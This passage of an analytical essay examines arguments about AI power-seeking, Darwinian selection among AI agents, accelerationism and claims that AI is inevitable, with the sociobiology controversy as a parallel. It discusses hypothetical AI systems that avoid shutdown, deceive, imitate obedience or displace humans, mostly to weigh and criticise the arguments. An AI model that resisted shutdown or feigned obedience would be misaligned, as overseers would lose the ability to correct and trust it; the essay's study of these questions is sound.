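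He also objects to the counting. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the system can never leave. If Off in the example became five such states, five eighths of reward functions would favour entering Dreamland. Either adding harmless states is an absurdly easy fix for the danger, or a clever system would treat all five as the same outcome, in which case the number of outcomes was never a good guide to what the system would do.

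The philosopher Gallow tested instrumental convergence by supposing that an agent's desires are chosen at random. Thorstad reports that Gallow found such an agent would have some tendency to keep its options open, but argued that disempowering humans might reduce those options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

These objections weaken the counting argument as a forecast, but they don't show that training will give AI systems values like Thorstad's. For evidence on that point, he asked GPT-4o whether, if its only aim were to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give every living human tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This suggests that such systems need not follow instructions so literally that they cause disaster, but a chat answer is weak evidence of how a more capable system would act over months with real resources. The dispute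 is now mostly about what goals training produces, which the theorems don't settle.

Thorstad's paper also shows that a word with two meanings can mislead in either direction. He points out that Turner and colleagues' results are just as compatible with an agent that wants to be in the best position to benefit humanity or save the whales. A reader who takes "seeks power" to describe a dictator is inferring something more sinister than the theorem supports.

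### What natural selection "favors"

Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, had earlier made a different argument that AI will seek power. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from three conditions under which Darwinian selection occurs in any population, living or not: its members vary, later members resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI agents could meet all three, since they differ, developers build new ones from old ones, and customers adopt some more widely than others.

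Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent just not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will do better whenever secretly breaking the law is an advantage. Rivals copy what works, and after many rounds of copying, agents with weak scruples are common, even though hardly anyone set out to build them.

Hendrycks uses "fitness" to mean how much a system propagates. "Natural selection favors AIs over humans" therefore means that AI systems will spread and take over what humans now do, whether or not that is good. He calls behaviour "selfish" when it spreads an agent's own information, often to others' detriment, even if the agent has no selfish intention. His first example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass so that a grazing animal will eat the ant. An AI that takes over a task and leaves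 a worker jobless is often selfish in this sense too, even if it has no concept of a human. He took this usage from biology, where Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* had already caused similar confusion.

Hendrycks goes beyond the technical sense, though. He introduces "selfishness" as the best summary of a set of "undesirable traits", and he writes of AIs "willing to be deceptive, power-seeking, and immoral", so a reader who takes "selfish" as a criticism has understood part of what he means. "Favors" is easier to misread, because in ordinary English someone who favours one side wants it to win, and nothing else in the title rules out that meaning.

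The paper rules out reading it as approval. Its abstract describes the likely traits of successful AI agents as undesirable, and one subsection is titled "Evolution Is Not for the Good of the Species". There Hendrycks reports with alarm that some leading figures in technology, including the AI researcher Richard Sutton, would welcome AI as humanity's successor. He writes that many of them seem to be "conflating evolution with progress and goodness". He replies that evolution gave people an appetite for sugar that makes them ill and a preference for kin that feeds racism. It also produces arms races between claws and shells that often leave species no better off than their ancestors.

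His remedies point the same way, since they are all attempts to interfere with selection:

- Developers should give AI systems objectives that balance several moral theories, an "artificial conscience" that blocks immoral actions, and inner workings that people can inspect.
- Cooperating AI systems, tied closely to humans, should band together against any system that tries to dominate.
- Governments should regulate AI somewhat as they regulate aviation, but before the accidents instead of after them.
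- Companies and countries should cooperate on an unprecedented scale to remove the competitive pressure.

Hendrycks also advises against giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, because that would limit people's ability to influence which systems spread. Nobody who thought the systems that selection favors deserved to win would propose any of this. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, calls it an "unfortunate truth" that AIs will be "more fit than humans", expressing disapproval right beside the technical term "fit".

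### Breeders and feral machines

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich dispute the forecast without questioning its author's motives. They point out that AI systems are selected by people, who can plan ahead and select for docility, obedience and non-aggression, as breeders did with dogs. Even a ruthless market might not favour selfish machines, since customers generally want products that do as they are told.

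Hendrycks had tried to answer this point in an appendix. He argued that the people who choose are themselves under pressure, so they select whatever keeps them competitive rather than what they would ideally want. He also noted that a system can spread by merely appearing useful. Customers who want an obedient system may buy one that only imitates obedience convincingly. Boudry and Friederich are right that selection by people differs from selection in the wild, but that difference protects people only to the extent that buyers can tell what they are buying and are free to refuse it.

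Both sides agree that AI evolving without human control could be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich accept that the danger could be grave if AI systems began "going feral", reproducing on their own and competing in a truly Darwinian way. In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in *PNAS* that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, whose researchers took part in the work. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, praised their distinction between "breeder" settings, which humans control, and open "ecosystem" settings, but added that regulators would need a measurable threshold to tell when a system had passed from one to the other.

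Boudry replied that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close such a regime is. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he also called the title of Hendrycks's paper "disturbing". *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answers his commentary by appealing to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This is a bridge premise, and because they state it openly, Boudry can dispute it separately from the biology.

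### Words with two senses

Much of the vocabulary of these arguments has one meaning in a model and another in conversation.

| Word | In the argument | In ordinary speech |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Scores highest under a given reward function | Best |
| Rational | Suited to the agent's goal | Reasonable, defensible |
| Fit | Spreads more than its rivals | Healthy, worthy |
| Favours | Leads to more copies of | Prefers, sides with |
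| Wins | Displaces its competitors | Earns a prize |
| Power | Ability to achieve many goals | Control over other people |
| Selfish | Spreads its own information at others' expense | Greedy, inconsiderate |

The first five can sound like praise and the last two like accusations. "Selection favours selfish AIs" contains both "favours" and "selfish", so a reader could take it either way. These words differ slightly from "cruel" or "brave", which philosophers call thick concepts because they describe and evaluate at once. In a theorem, "optimal" only describes, and the reader adds the evaluation out of habit.

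Replacing a word like "optimal" with its definition shows whether the author approves or the word merely sounds approving. "It is optimal to resist shutdown" becomes "under most reward functions, resisting shutdown scores higher", which does not sound like encouragement. Likewise, when Hendrycks writes that the winner of an AI arms race would be "the AIs themselves", he means that they would end up in control. It is harder to establish how often readers confuse the descriptive sense of these words with the approving one. Bostrom's care with "rationality" shows that he expected the confusion, and the Utrecht blog post is one example of something like it.

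### The charge of projection

Some critics think people who argue that AI will seek power are describing themselves more than machines. Turner and colleagues cite the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker in connection with the objection that fear of power-seeking AI comes from anthropomorphism, the habit of crediting other things with human traits. On this view, evolution gave humans an urge to dominate, but people need not build one into a machine. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a more pointed version of the charge in a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, arguing that when people in Silicon Valley imagine a superintelligence that devours the world in pursuit of its goal, they are imagining a company much like their own.

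Chiang's charge is similar to attributed approval. He thought technology executives found it natural to expect a machine that would devour the world because they were used to pursuing growth above all else. He did not suggest that they wanted such a machine, and people can sincerely dread a trait that they project onto machines.

Bostrom opened his paper by warning against anthropomorphism. He borrowed an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky: old magazine covers showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress, which wrongly assumed that a giant insect would share the artist's tastes. Bostrom wrote that an artificial mind need not care about anything humans care about, but argued that it would still have a use for survival and resources. Turner and colleagues similarly trace the tendency to seek power to the structure of the choices a system faces. In the shutdown example,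 a system that values only outcome C will avoid Off because it could not reach C from there, even if it has no instinct for self-preservation.

This answers the charge that the argument quietly assumes a human lust for power. It is a weaker answer to Chiang, because his criticism could apply equally to single-mindedness. The system in the example maximises one number and has no scruples beyond it, and Thorstad's point about the bank is that most people are not like that. Companies under pressure to maximise profit may resemble the system more closely. But even if Chiang is right about where this picture of AI came from, developers might still build systems that fit it, and only evidence about those systems can show whether they have.

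### Accelerationists and the "will of the universe"

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants AI and other technology to advance as fast as possible. Its founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), came out in July 2022, eight months before Hendrycks's paper. Both names are pseudonyms, and "Beff Jezos" is the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The text gives a "physics-first" account in which life emerged because matter rearranges itself to capture energy, and intelligence and markets continue the same process.

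So far this resembles Hendrycks's picture of an impersonal process that spreads whatever is good at spreading. But the notes go on to set an aim. In a passage quoted in *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, Jezos and bayeslord say that the movement aims to follow the "will of the universe" by "leaning into the thermodynamic bias towards futures with greater and smarter civilizations". Written out, the argument is roughly this:

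- Descriptive premise: The universe tends towards larger and smarter civilisations that capture more energy, and AI is the next step.
- Bridge premise: People ought to help along whatever the universe tends towards.
- Normative conclusion: People ought to speed up AI.

Even if thermodynamics has such a bias, which is a question for physicists, the bridge premise that we should promote whatever the universe tends towards still fails. The universe also tends towards burnt-out stars, but accelerationists don't want to speed that up. Jezos and bayeslord chose the tendency they like, which suggests that they valued intelligence before they looked at the physics.

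A better bridge premise for them would be that more intelligence and consciousness in the universe is good, whoever or whatever has it. Other lines in their notes fit this reading. In extracts posted in a discussion of *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* on LessWrong, they say they have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life, and hope to spread "the light of consciousness/intelligence" to the stars. They add that if every species among our ancestors had feared "evolutionary forks" from itself, our own intelligence would never have emerged. With this premise, the physics is only a prediction of how more intelligence and consciousness will come about. People who care about the survival of humans in particular will reject the premise on ethical grounds, but they won't have found an error in the argument's logic.

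Readers who hear approval in the accelerationists' notes are right. The accelerationists say they aim to accelerate the process, and they would still be saying so if neutral terms replaced "bias" and "will of the universe". In his reply to those who would welcome AI successors, Hendrycks partly accepts their cosmic ambitions for the sake of argument. He calculates that if they slowed AI down, they would lose at worst a few colonised galaxies for each year of delay, which is negligible beside the risk that haste destroys everything they hope for.

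## When does "it is coming anyway" become a reason to build it?

Accelerationists appeal to thermodynamics, but people can get from the claim that AI is inevitable to a call for building it without any physics. The claim is only a prediction, so drawing a conclusion from it about what people ought to do takes another premise. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, the start-up Mechanize and Anthropic all draw such conclusions, each using a different premise.

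### Sutton on succession

Sutton, whose readiness to welcome AI successors alarmed Hendrycks, is one of the founders of reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, computer science's equivalent of a Nobel Prize. He gave a four-step case for what he calls succession in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. Humanity has no government or organisation that can impose a single view of how to run the world.
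2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI, or people augmented with AI, will inevitably take over from humanity as it is today. He allows that this could go well or badly.

In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton suggests viewing AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and says that, if so, people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Taken literally, this advice depends on the further premise that people should embrace whatever is inevitable, which would include an asteroid strike that nobody could prevent.

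Sutton gave Patel better reasons to build AI. He said people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so building one would be a triumph. In his view, it would also begin a new stage in the history of the universe, after stars, planets and life. Until now, intelligent beings have reproduced without knowing how intelligence works, but designers who understood it could change it at will. Sutton also thinks the present state of humanity is "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change.

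None of these reasons depends on inevitability. If designed minds are a magnificent achievement, they are worth building even if people could easily prevent them. Patel accepted all four steps but still was not comfortable with the result. He said a Russian who wanted to be rid of the tsar should have asked what kind of revolution was being proposed before joining it. Patel and Sutton agree about the forecast but disagree about how good the predicted outcome would be, so more evidence for the forecast would not resolve their disagreement.

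The forecast has weak points. Thorstad's objection to the power-seeking argument applies to step four, since being able to gain power is not the same as wanting it. Step one describes how badly humanity coordinates now, but humanity could get better at acting as a group and choose which technologies to develop. Sutton's argument therefore depends on humanity staying divided until superintelligence arrives. In the same abstract, he opposes one kind of unity, warning against "centralized control based on fear/safety" and recommending decentralised cooperation. Somebody who dreads succession could accept his reasoning and try to change the condition that step one describes.

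### Mechanize and the stream in the valley

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way.

Their evidence is mostly historical. Inventors often arrive at the same thing independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Whole societies have also developed in similar ways. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, he found irrigated fields, street grids, tax officials and a standing army, although the two civilisations had developed apart for over 10,000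 years.

Barnett and his co-founders admit that countries have held back nuclear power and human cloning. But nuclear power had substitutes, such as coal and gas, and cloning would take many decades to give anyone an advantage. Many countries built nuclear weapons, which had no substitute, despite efforts to limit their spread. The founders put AI in the same class as nuclear weapons because machines could in principle do any task, so a country that refused AI would quickly fall far behind. They also expect AI that replaces workers to beat AI that assists them, since robots that clean on their own can work in a thousand rooms at once, while a cleaner with a better vacuum can work in only one.

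They conclude that the only real choice is "whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for others to start it. That is still a choice, and a forecast cannot settle it. They settle it in a short section near the end, where they predict that full automation will bring abundance and medical cures worth far more than its costs. Written out, the argument is:

- Descriptive premise: Somebody will automate all work eventually, and people can affect only when.
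- Bridge premise: Full automation would do far more good than harm, and people ought to hasten such things.
- Normative conclusion: People ought to hasten full automation.

Anyone who accepts the bridge premise has a reason to speed up automation even if humanity could easily prevent it. But someone who thinks full automation would be a disaster can treat the forecast that it is coming anyway as a reason to delay it for as long as possible. Inevitability is an argument only against trying to prevent automation altogether. Yet Barnett and colleagues spend most of their essay on inevitability and only two paragraphs on the benefits of automation.

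The benefits needed more space, partly because Barnett had guessed earlier in 2025 that there was a two in three chance of wages falling below subsistence level within 100 years, as AI took over human work. Luke Drago quotes the passage in *Technocalvinism*. Mechanize expects people to live well anyway, on investments, government support and charity. Drago replies that many oil-rich states have had little need for their people's work and have treated them badly. This dispute is about the bridge premise, and examples of simultaneous invention don't help settle it.

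### Can societies refuse a technology?

Drago, who co-founded a company that builds AI to help people compete with automation, also disputes the forecast. Drago's title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides whom to save and whom to damn before they are born. Technocalvinism is the belief that technology is equally beyond human control, "leaving you blameless for your actions". Against this belief, Drago notes that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts, and that builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. Governments and investors paid for renewable energy long before it could compete with fossil fuels, and now it can.

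These cases are evidence against the sweeping claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in the same order regardless of its choices. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that nobody forgoes a technology that offers quick, overwhelming advantages. Drago calls the narrower claim unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always say that a technology people gave up wasn't decisive. Defenders could answer this objection by defining "decisive" in advance. Drago also argues that people who truly believed in inevitability wouldn't bother to recruit for it. This argument is weaker, because people can believe a technology is inevitable and still try to change when it arrives, as Mechanize openly does.

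Allan Dafoe studied such questions as an academic before working on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he gave the example of Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. As he tells it, the government gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, and Japan did without firearms for roughly 200 years. Then, in 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry arrived from America with steamships and cannon, and Japan soon began modernising as fast as it could. Dafoe argues that technology opens a door and military and economic competition "forces us through".

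Japan held out against guns for far longer than most advocates of an AI pause would ask. But it was an island, and AI developers have much closer rivals. Perry also came from a country that had never agreed to give up guns, so the episode shows what can happen when one society refuses a technology alone, not when all the competitors refuse it together.

Views like Dafoe's are often called technological determinism, the idea that technology follows a course people can do little to change and shapes society as it goes. He thinks scholars use the phrase mainly to dismiss claims that may well be true. In his doctoral department at Cornell, he was surprised to hear that determinism was a straw man that nobody serious defended. He thinks scholars disagree because those who study inventors up close see people making choices, while those who study centuries see patterns that nobody chose. He compares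 the second group to someone who notices that the tide is high when the Moon is overhead but can't explain how the Moon moves water. Experts on wind and ripples would be wrong to dismiss that observation.

Some critics complain that describing AI as inevitable leaves citizens unable to imagine alternatives. Dafoe answered that a naive picture of what is possible hurts people who want to shape history, because they will waste effort on changes the system resists. This seems right. Rejecting a forecast because somebody might use it as an excuse would be close to the moralistic fallacy. A label like "technocalvinism" makes it easy to reject forecasts for that reason, although Drago also argues about the facts.

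In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, distinguish the claim that AI will probably transform society from the claim that it inevitably will. They think the first claim assumes that machine intelligence is possible and recognisable, that history's long-run patterns will hold, and that technology will keep improving exponentially, while the second requires complete confidence in all of these assumptions. They recall that in 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal output, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Sceptics' forecasts have been wrong too. In 2005 Theodore Modis expected internet use to level off at around 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%.

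AI has advanced rapidly since Fisher and Severini wrote, and the claim that it will probably transform society is now much easier to defend. But that progress does not settle whether anyone could stop developing it. Fisher and Severini trace the claim that no one could to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who in 1983 declared a technological "singularity" inevitable and thought it unimportant how it would come about. Ten years later he added that the advantage of being first would be too great for people to resist. An inevitability argument of this kind depends on the competitive-pressure argument, and so assumes that the competitors cannot agree to stop. Fisher and Severini add that belief in inevitability may itself keep the competitors racing.

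### Four firms

A small example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose four firms could each build some powerful AI system, and the question is whether anyone will build it within ten years.

| Firms that abstain | Chance that somebody builds it | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | – |
| One | 93% | 2 points |
| Two | 88% | 5 points |
| Three | 75% | 13 points |
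| All four | 40% | 35 points |

When one firm abstains, the other three do almost everything it would have done, so the chance falls by only 2 points. When all four abstain, the chance falls to 40%, because only latecomers and foreign rivals are left to take their place. If each abstention had lowered the chance by only 2 points, it would have fallen to 87%.

"It will happen anyway" is therefore nearly true when one firm says it about its own decision, but false when all four say it about their combined decisions. If each firm reasons from its own case, all four build, and the chance stays at 95%. The claim can also be false for a single firm. If the other three have already stopped, the fourth firm's decision changes the chance by 35 percentage points.

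Mechanize could reply that a 40% chance of the system being built within ten years isn't prevention. If the chance stayed at 40% in every decade, the probability that somebody would build it within fifty years would be about 92%. This is a fair defence of the long-run forecast, but the chance of getting through the first decade without the system would be 60% instead of 5%, and a decade is a long time to prepare.

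### "Better us than them"

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document on how its AI model Claude should behave, Anthropic acknowledges that it is building what may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and calls this "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front than to leave the front to others. The step from that prediction to the decision to build relies on the premise that one should take part in something dangerous if doing so makes it less dangerous than staying out would.

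Many people accept that premise in other settings, such as when a decent official stays on in a bad government. Whether it supports building AI depends on the facts. In the example of the four firms, suppose the system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if anyone builds it, and one careful firm can lower this to 18% by joining in. These figures are also invented.

| Situation | Chance of being built | Risk if built | Overall risk |
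|---|---|---|---|
| Careful firm stays out, others build | 93% | 20% | 18.6% |
| Careful firm joins and makes AI safer | 95% | 18% | 17.1% |
| Careful firm joins and speeds up the race | 95% | 21% | about 20% |
| All four abstain | 40% | 20% | 8% |

Joining is better than staying out if the firm actually lowers the risk, even slightly. Joining does harm if it makes rivals hurry. The careful firm would do much better to get all four firms to abstain. If the other three had already stopped, it would have to cut the risk nearly in half, to below 11%, for building to be safer than stopping too. "Better us than them" is therefore also an argument for seeking an agreement, and for leaving the race once there is one.

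The effect on rivals is the hardest to estimate. The commentator Philipp Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, treats it as the premise the argument depends on. Anthropic expected that competing on safety would pull other companies upward, in a "race to the top". Dubach thinks this expectation is coming into conflict with what the company has become, a business that investors valued at $380 billion in February 2026. Its size gives the company a strong interest in concluding that it should carry on, but doesn't show that it has made its rivals more reckless. Better evidence would come from comparing the safety practices that other companies adopted because of Anthropic with the launches they rushed because of it.

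It is easy to read more into this argument than Anthropic put there. Business Today's *AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history* (2026) reported the company as arguing that building powerful AI is "unavoidable and must be done by safety-focused labs". The article dropped the argument's "if" and changed "better" to "must". In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took Amodei's January essay to affirm a commitment to racing because others will go ahead regardless. He is right that Anthropic approves of its own part in the race, but it can do so and still wish there were no race. A reader who concludes that the company favours a race wrongly attributes approval to it.

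The assumption that others will build it anyway can also stop being true within months. In a later post, Amodei wrote that measures such as transparency laws and export controls on chips were "not enough", but had "felt like all that was possible". He wrote that the evidence of AI's power and risks had since become undeniable, above all because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. By September the heads of several companies had made commitments related to a slowdown. A firm that bases its conduct on the belief that its rivals will never accept certain limits needs to keep asking them whether they would.

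### If nobody could stop it

Suppose Mechanize is right, and even all firms and governments acting together could not prevent advanced AI. Philosophers commonly hold that "ought implies can", meaning that people have a duty to do something only if they can do it. On that principle, nobody would have a duty to prevent advanced AI, and it would be unfair to blame an engineer or a minister for failing to.

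If an outcome is inevitable, that only removes the duty to prevent it. Everyone dies eventually, so doctors have no duty to make their patients immortal. This doesn't mean doctors should hasten death or approve of it, and they can still do a great deal about when and how it comes. Likewise, if AI were certain to arrive, that would give nobody a duty to build it or a reason to approve of it. People may warm to an outcome once it looks certain, but their change of mood isn't a reason to think the outcome is good.

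Even Keller, who believes that technology largely determines what societies are like, doesn't treat inevitability as reason enough to build something. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller points out that Britain was bound to lose its empire sooner or later, but that Canada and Australia gained independence slowly and peacefully, while in India millions of people lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died. Keller thinks faster AI may be worth its risks, but wants Mechanize to argue for that properly. People who speed AI up leave society less time to prepare, and Keller says they should not pretend to be "innocent agents of gravity".

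"Ought implies can" also has to be applied to the right agent. In the four-firm example, no firm has a duty to bring the chance down to 40% alone, because none can, but the four together can. Each can also do its share, for instance by offering to stop if the others will and by accepting inspections to prove it has stopped. Amodei wrote in January that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He didn't say in that line who would hand it over, but Anthropic is one of the few companies that could.

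## Why was sociobiology read as a defence of the behaviour it explained?

Fifty years before *AI 2027*, critics accused the Harvard biologist Edward O. Wilson of defending war, male dominance and inequality by explaining them. In *Sociobiology: The New Synthesis*, published in the summer of 1975, Wilson gathered research on why animals cooperate, fight and live in groups. He usually asked how a social behaviour could have helped animals leave more descendants, so that any genes behind it spread. Twenty-five of the book's twenty-seven chapters are mostly about animals, especially insects, but nearly all the controversy was over the other two.

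### What Wilson claimed about humans

Wilson began his last chapter by asking readers to look at humans as zoologists from another planet might if they were cataloguing the social species on Earth. From that distance, he wrote, the humanities and social sciences "shrink to specialized branches of biology". He described traits he thought were widespread in human societies, including defending territory, trading favours, accepting indoctrination and making war, and suggested how natural selection could have produced them. For example, homosexual men might have had few children but helped close relatives raise theirs, which would have spread the genes they shared.

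E. O. Wilson wrote that in humans the genes had "given away most of their sovereignty", and he later explained that the idea that warfare was widespread among early humans was only a working hypothesis. So he was claiming that genes make some kinds of society easier to live in than others, not that they fix what people do.

### The letter and the reply

In November 1975 sixteen people from the Boston area, including Wilson's Harvard colleagues Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, answered a favourable review of the book with a letter to *The New York Review of Books*, *Against "Sociobiology"* (Allen, Beckwith and colleagues, 1975). They argued that theories like Wilson's kept coming back, however often scientists refuted them, because such theories offered "a genetic justification of the status quo". They quoted the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, who called the growth of a large business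 "merely a survival of the fittest". They also linked earlier theories of this kind to American sterilisation laws and to the gas chambers of Nazi Germany.

They attributed the following argument to Wilson:

- What exists is adaptive, meaning that it helps its bearers to leave descendants.
- What is adaptive is good.
- Therefore what exists is good.

The middle line is a bridge premise, and the signatories did not quote Wilson stating it. They also supplied evidence against the first line. They complained that he treated social unrest as maladaptive and called people's responses to other groups "still crude and primitive". They took this to show that he called a behaviour adaptive only when he liked it. But someone who considers hostility to strangers a primitive leftover is not arguing that whatever exists is good.

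Wilson replied in December that on the most crucial points he had "said the opposite of what is claimed". The signatories had accused him of making human slavery look natural by writing about slavery in ants. He quoted an article he had published that June, which asked whether ant slavery held any lesson for humans and answered, "Probably not." He also quoted his warning about the naturalistic fallacy, published in *The New York Times Magazine* a month before the letter. He had argued there that a genetic bias could never justify continuing a practice. A readiness to fight rival groups may have helped our Neolithic ancestors, but it could now lead to "global suicide", and raising as many children as possible, which had once brought security, now brought environmental disaster.

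These passages are good evidence that Wilson did not approve of everything he explained. But both come from magazine articles in which, as he put it, he felt freer to give his own opinions. Someone who had read only the book would not have seen the warning, much as readers of the PDF of *AI 2027* miss the disclaimer on its website.

Wilson's examples also leave open whether what is adaptive is good. The Harvard Crimson reported that November that he answered the charge of committing the naturalistic fallacy by arguing that what exists may well be destructive to the species. This is an argument only against the view that everything that exists is adaptive, so a reader who thought that what is adaptive is good could agree with him about war and overpopulation and still think so.

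### Three charges

Allen and her co-signatories made three charges at once, and each needs a different kind of answer.

| Charge | What bears on it | Does Wilson's disclaimer answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| The science is weak | Evidence about genes and behaviour | No |
| Wilson approves of the status quo | What else Wilson wrote and did | Largely |
| Such theories help those who approve of it, whatever Wilson intends | How people use the theories | No |

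The charges became easier to tell apart in March 1976, when the journal *BioScience* printed a critique and a response. The critics now had 35 members and called themselves the Sociobiology Study Group of Science for the People. They wrote in *Sociobiology: Another Biological Determinism* (1976) that the issue was "not the motivation of individual creators of determinist theories" but the way such theories make aggression, male dominance and inequality look legitimate.

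Much of their article is about the science. They found no direct evidence that genes code for religion, hierarchy or hatred of foreigners. They noticed that Wilson began one passage by assuming, for argument's sake, that a taste for indoctrination evolves, and soon wrote about "conformer genes" as if they were known to exist. They objected to the word "slavery" for ants that raise captured young from other species, and asked why it shouldn't be called domestication, since these ants work without compulsion. In their view, biologists described animals in terms of human institutions and then treated those institutions as examples of something found throughout nature.

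The group also thought that no observation could count against the theory, concluding that "nothing is explained because everything is explained." In their view, the theory could explain selfishness by ordinary selection, helping relatives by kin selection, because relatives share genes, and helping strangers by expecting the favour to be returned.

Wilson (1976), in *Academic Vigilantism and the Political Significance of Sociobiology*, answered that complex behaviour depends on large numbers of genes, and that nobody could bring up human beings to live like ring-tailed lemurs or hamadryas baboons. That is a fair argument for some genetic influence on distinctively human traits, but it gives little support to any particular explanation of war or homosexuality. He also showed that his critics had ignored his hedges. They accused him of stating as a fact that genetic differences underlie cultural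 ones, and he quoted sentences from the same page containing "might" and "could". However, the phrase they had quoted contains neither word. No statement about "is" and "ought" could have settled these disputes, whoever was right.

The group did not really give up the charge about Wilson's motives. In the same article they wrote that determinist theories match "the socioeconomic prejudices of the writer", and they attributed the habit of finding every social arrangement adaptive to "a deeply conservative politics", so Wilson had reason to feel accused. Wilson replied that he was "ideologically indifferent" to how far genes determine behaviour, and that the evidence put humans closer to the environmental end of the scale.

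The charge about how people use such theories is the hardest to answer with a disclaimer. Science for the People's *Sociobiology*, an article in the critics' magazine, describes these theories as helping to convince people that revolutionary changes in class and sex roles are impossible. Lewontin later gave a broader account in a Tanner Lecture. He thought people had built up biological determinism over two centuries to deal with the contradiction in societies that profess equality but are plainly unequal.

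Wilson called the critics' reasoning the Fallacy of the Political Consequent, the assumption that each theory of human nature belongs to one political camp. He pointed out that the psychologist B. F. Skinner shared the study group's view that the environment shapes nearly everything people do, yet the radical left detested Skinner's politics. He also quoted the left-wing linguist Noam Chomsky, who thought that belief in infinitely malleable people suits tyrants because it leaves nothing in human nature for them to violate.

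Wilson was right that neither theory logically commits anyone to a political party. But the critics could accept this and still say that people with power find one theory more useful in practice. In the passage Wilson quoted, Chomsky conceded that ideas of immutable human nature "can be and have been employed" to defend established privilege.

### The critics' best evidence

Some of the strongest evidence for the charge about how sociobiology was used came after the *BioScience* exchange. In a 1979 letter to The New York Review of Books, Joseph Alper, Jonathan Beckwith and eleven others collected examples from the press. One was a *Business Week* article, "A Genetic Defense of the Free Market", which claimed that government programmes forcing people to be less selfish than their genes make them are "preordained to fail". According to the letter, *Newsweek* and *Time* had both commented on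 the inevitability of male dominance. These articles show that journalists used sociobiology this way, but not how many readers changed their minds or whether *Business Week* would have found another argument for free markets without it.

The critics could also quote Wilson. In the same magazine article where he warned against the naturalistic fallacy, he guessed that even in the freest and most egalitarian future society "men are likely to play a disproportionate role" in politics, business and science. The Harvard Crimson's *Sociobiology* reproduces the passage. He made nearly the same prediction in his next book, *On Human Nature* (1978), and added that a society could correct the imbalance only through regulation that would endanger some personal freedoms.

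Wilson did not call this imbalance good, so he had not committed the naturalistic fallacy. He had made a forecast and claimed that changing the imbalance would mean giving something up. A reader who believes both claims may well conclude that the change isn't worth attempting, and pointing out that "is" does not imply "ought" doesn't refute that conclusion. It depends on whether the claims are right, and Alper, Beckwith and their co-signatories replied that Wilson had no evidence for either. Wilson himself had written in *BioScience* that if human beings were completely fixed, "the status quo could be justified as unavoidable", though he thought no reasonable person believed they were. It follows that exaggerating how fixed people are could do political harm even if every reader understood the difference between "is" and "ought".

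He also sometimes drew political lessons from biology. In the *BioScience* response, a few paragraphs before he named the Fallacy of the Political Consequent, he wrote that our evolved emotions should make people reserved about "proposals for radical social change based on utopian intuition". He added that, if his view of biology was correct, people have innate rights, rooted in their drives for survival and self-esteem. He moved from "is" to "ought" there without stating the premise that step needs.

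Wilson's hopes for ethics were the most awkward point for his defence. In *Sociobiology* he suggested that ethics should perhaps be "removed temporarily from the hands of the philosophers and biologicized". He wanted more than a scientific study of moral behaviour, though the line can be read that way. The New Atlantis' *The Evolutionary Ethics of E. O. Wilson* describes his project as one that might eventually establish a stable and lasting ethical code. According to Rottschaefer and Martinsen, Peter Singer found much of value in sociobiology but firmly rejected Wilson's belief that it could supply ultimate ethical principles. In 1985 Wilson and the philosopher Michael Ruse even called ethics "an illusion put in place by natural selection", a line that heads Ruse (2009), *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics*.

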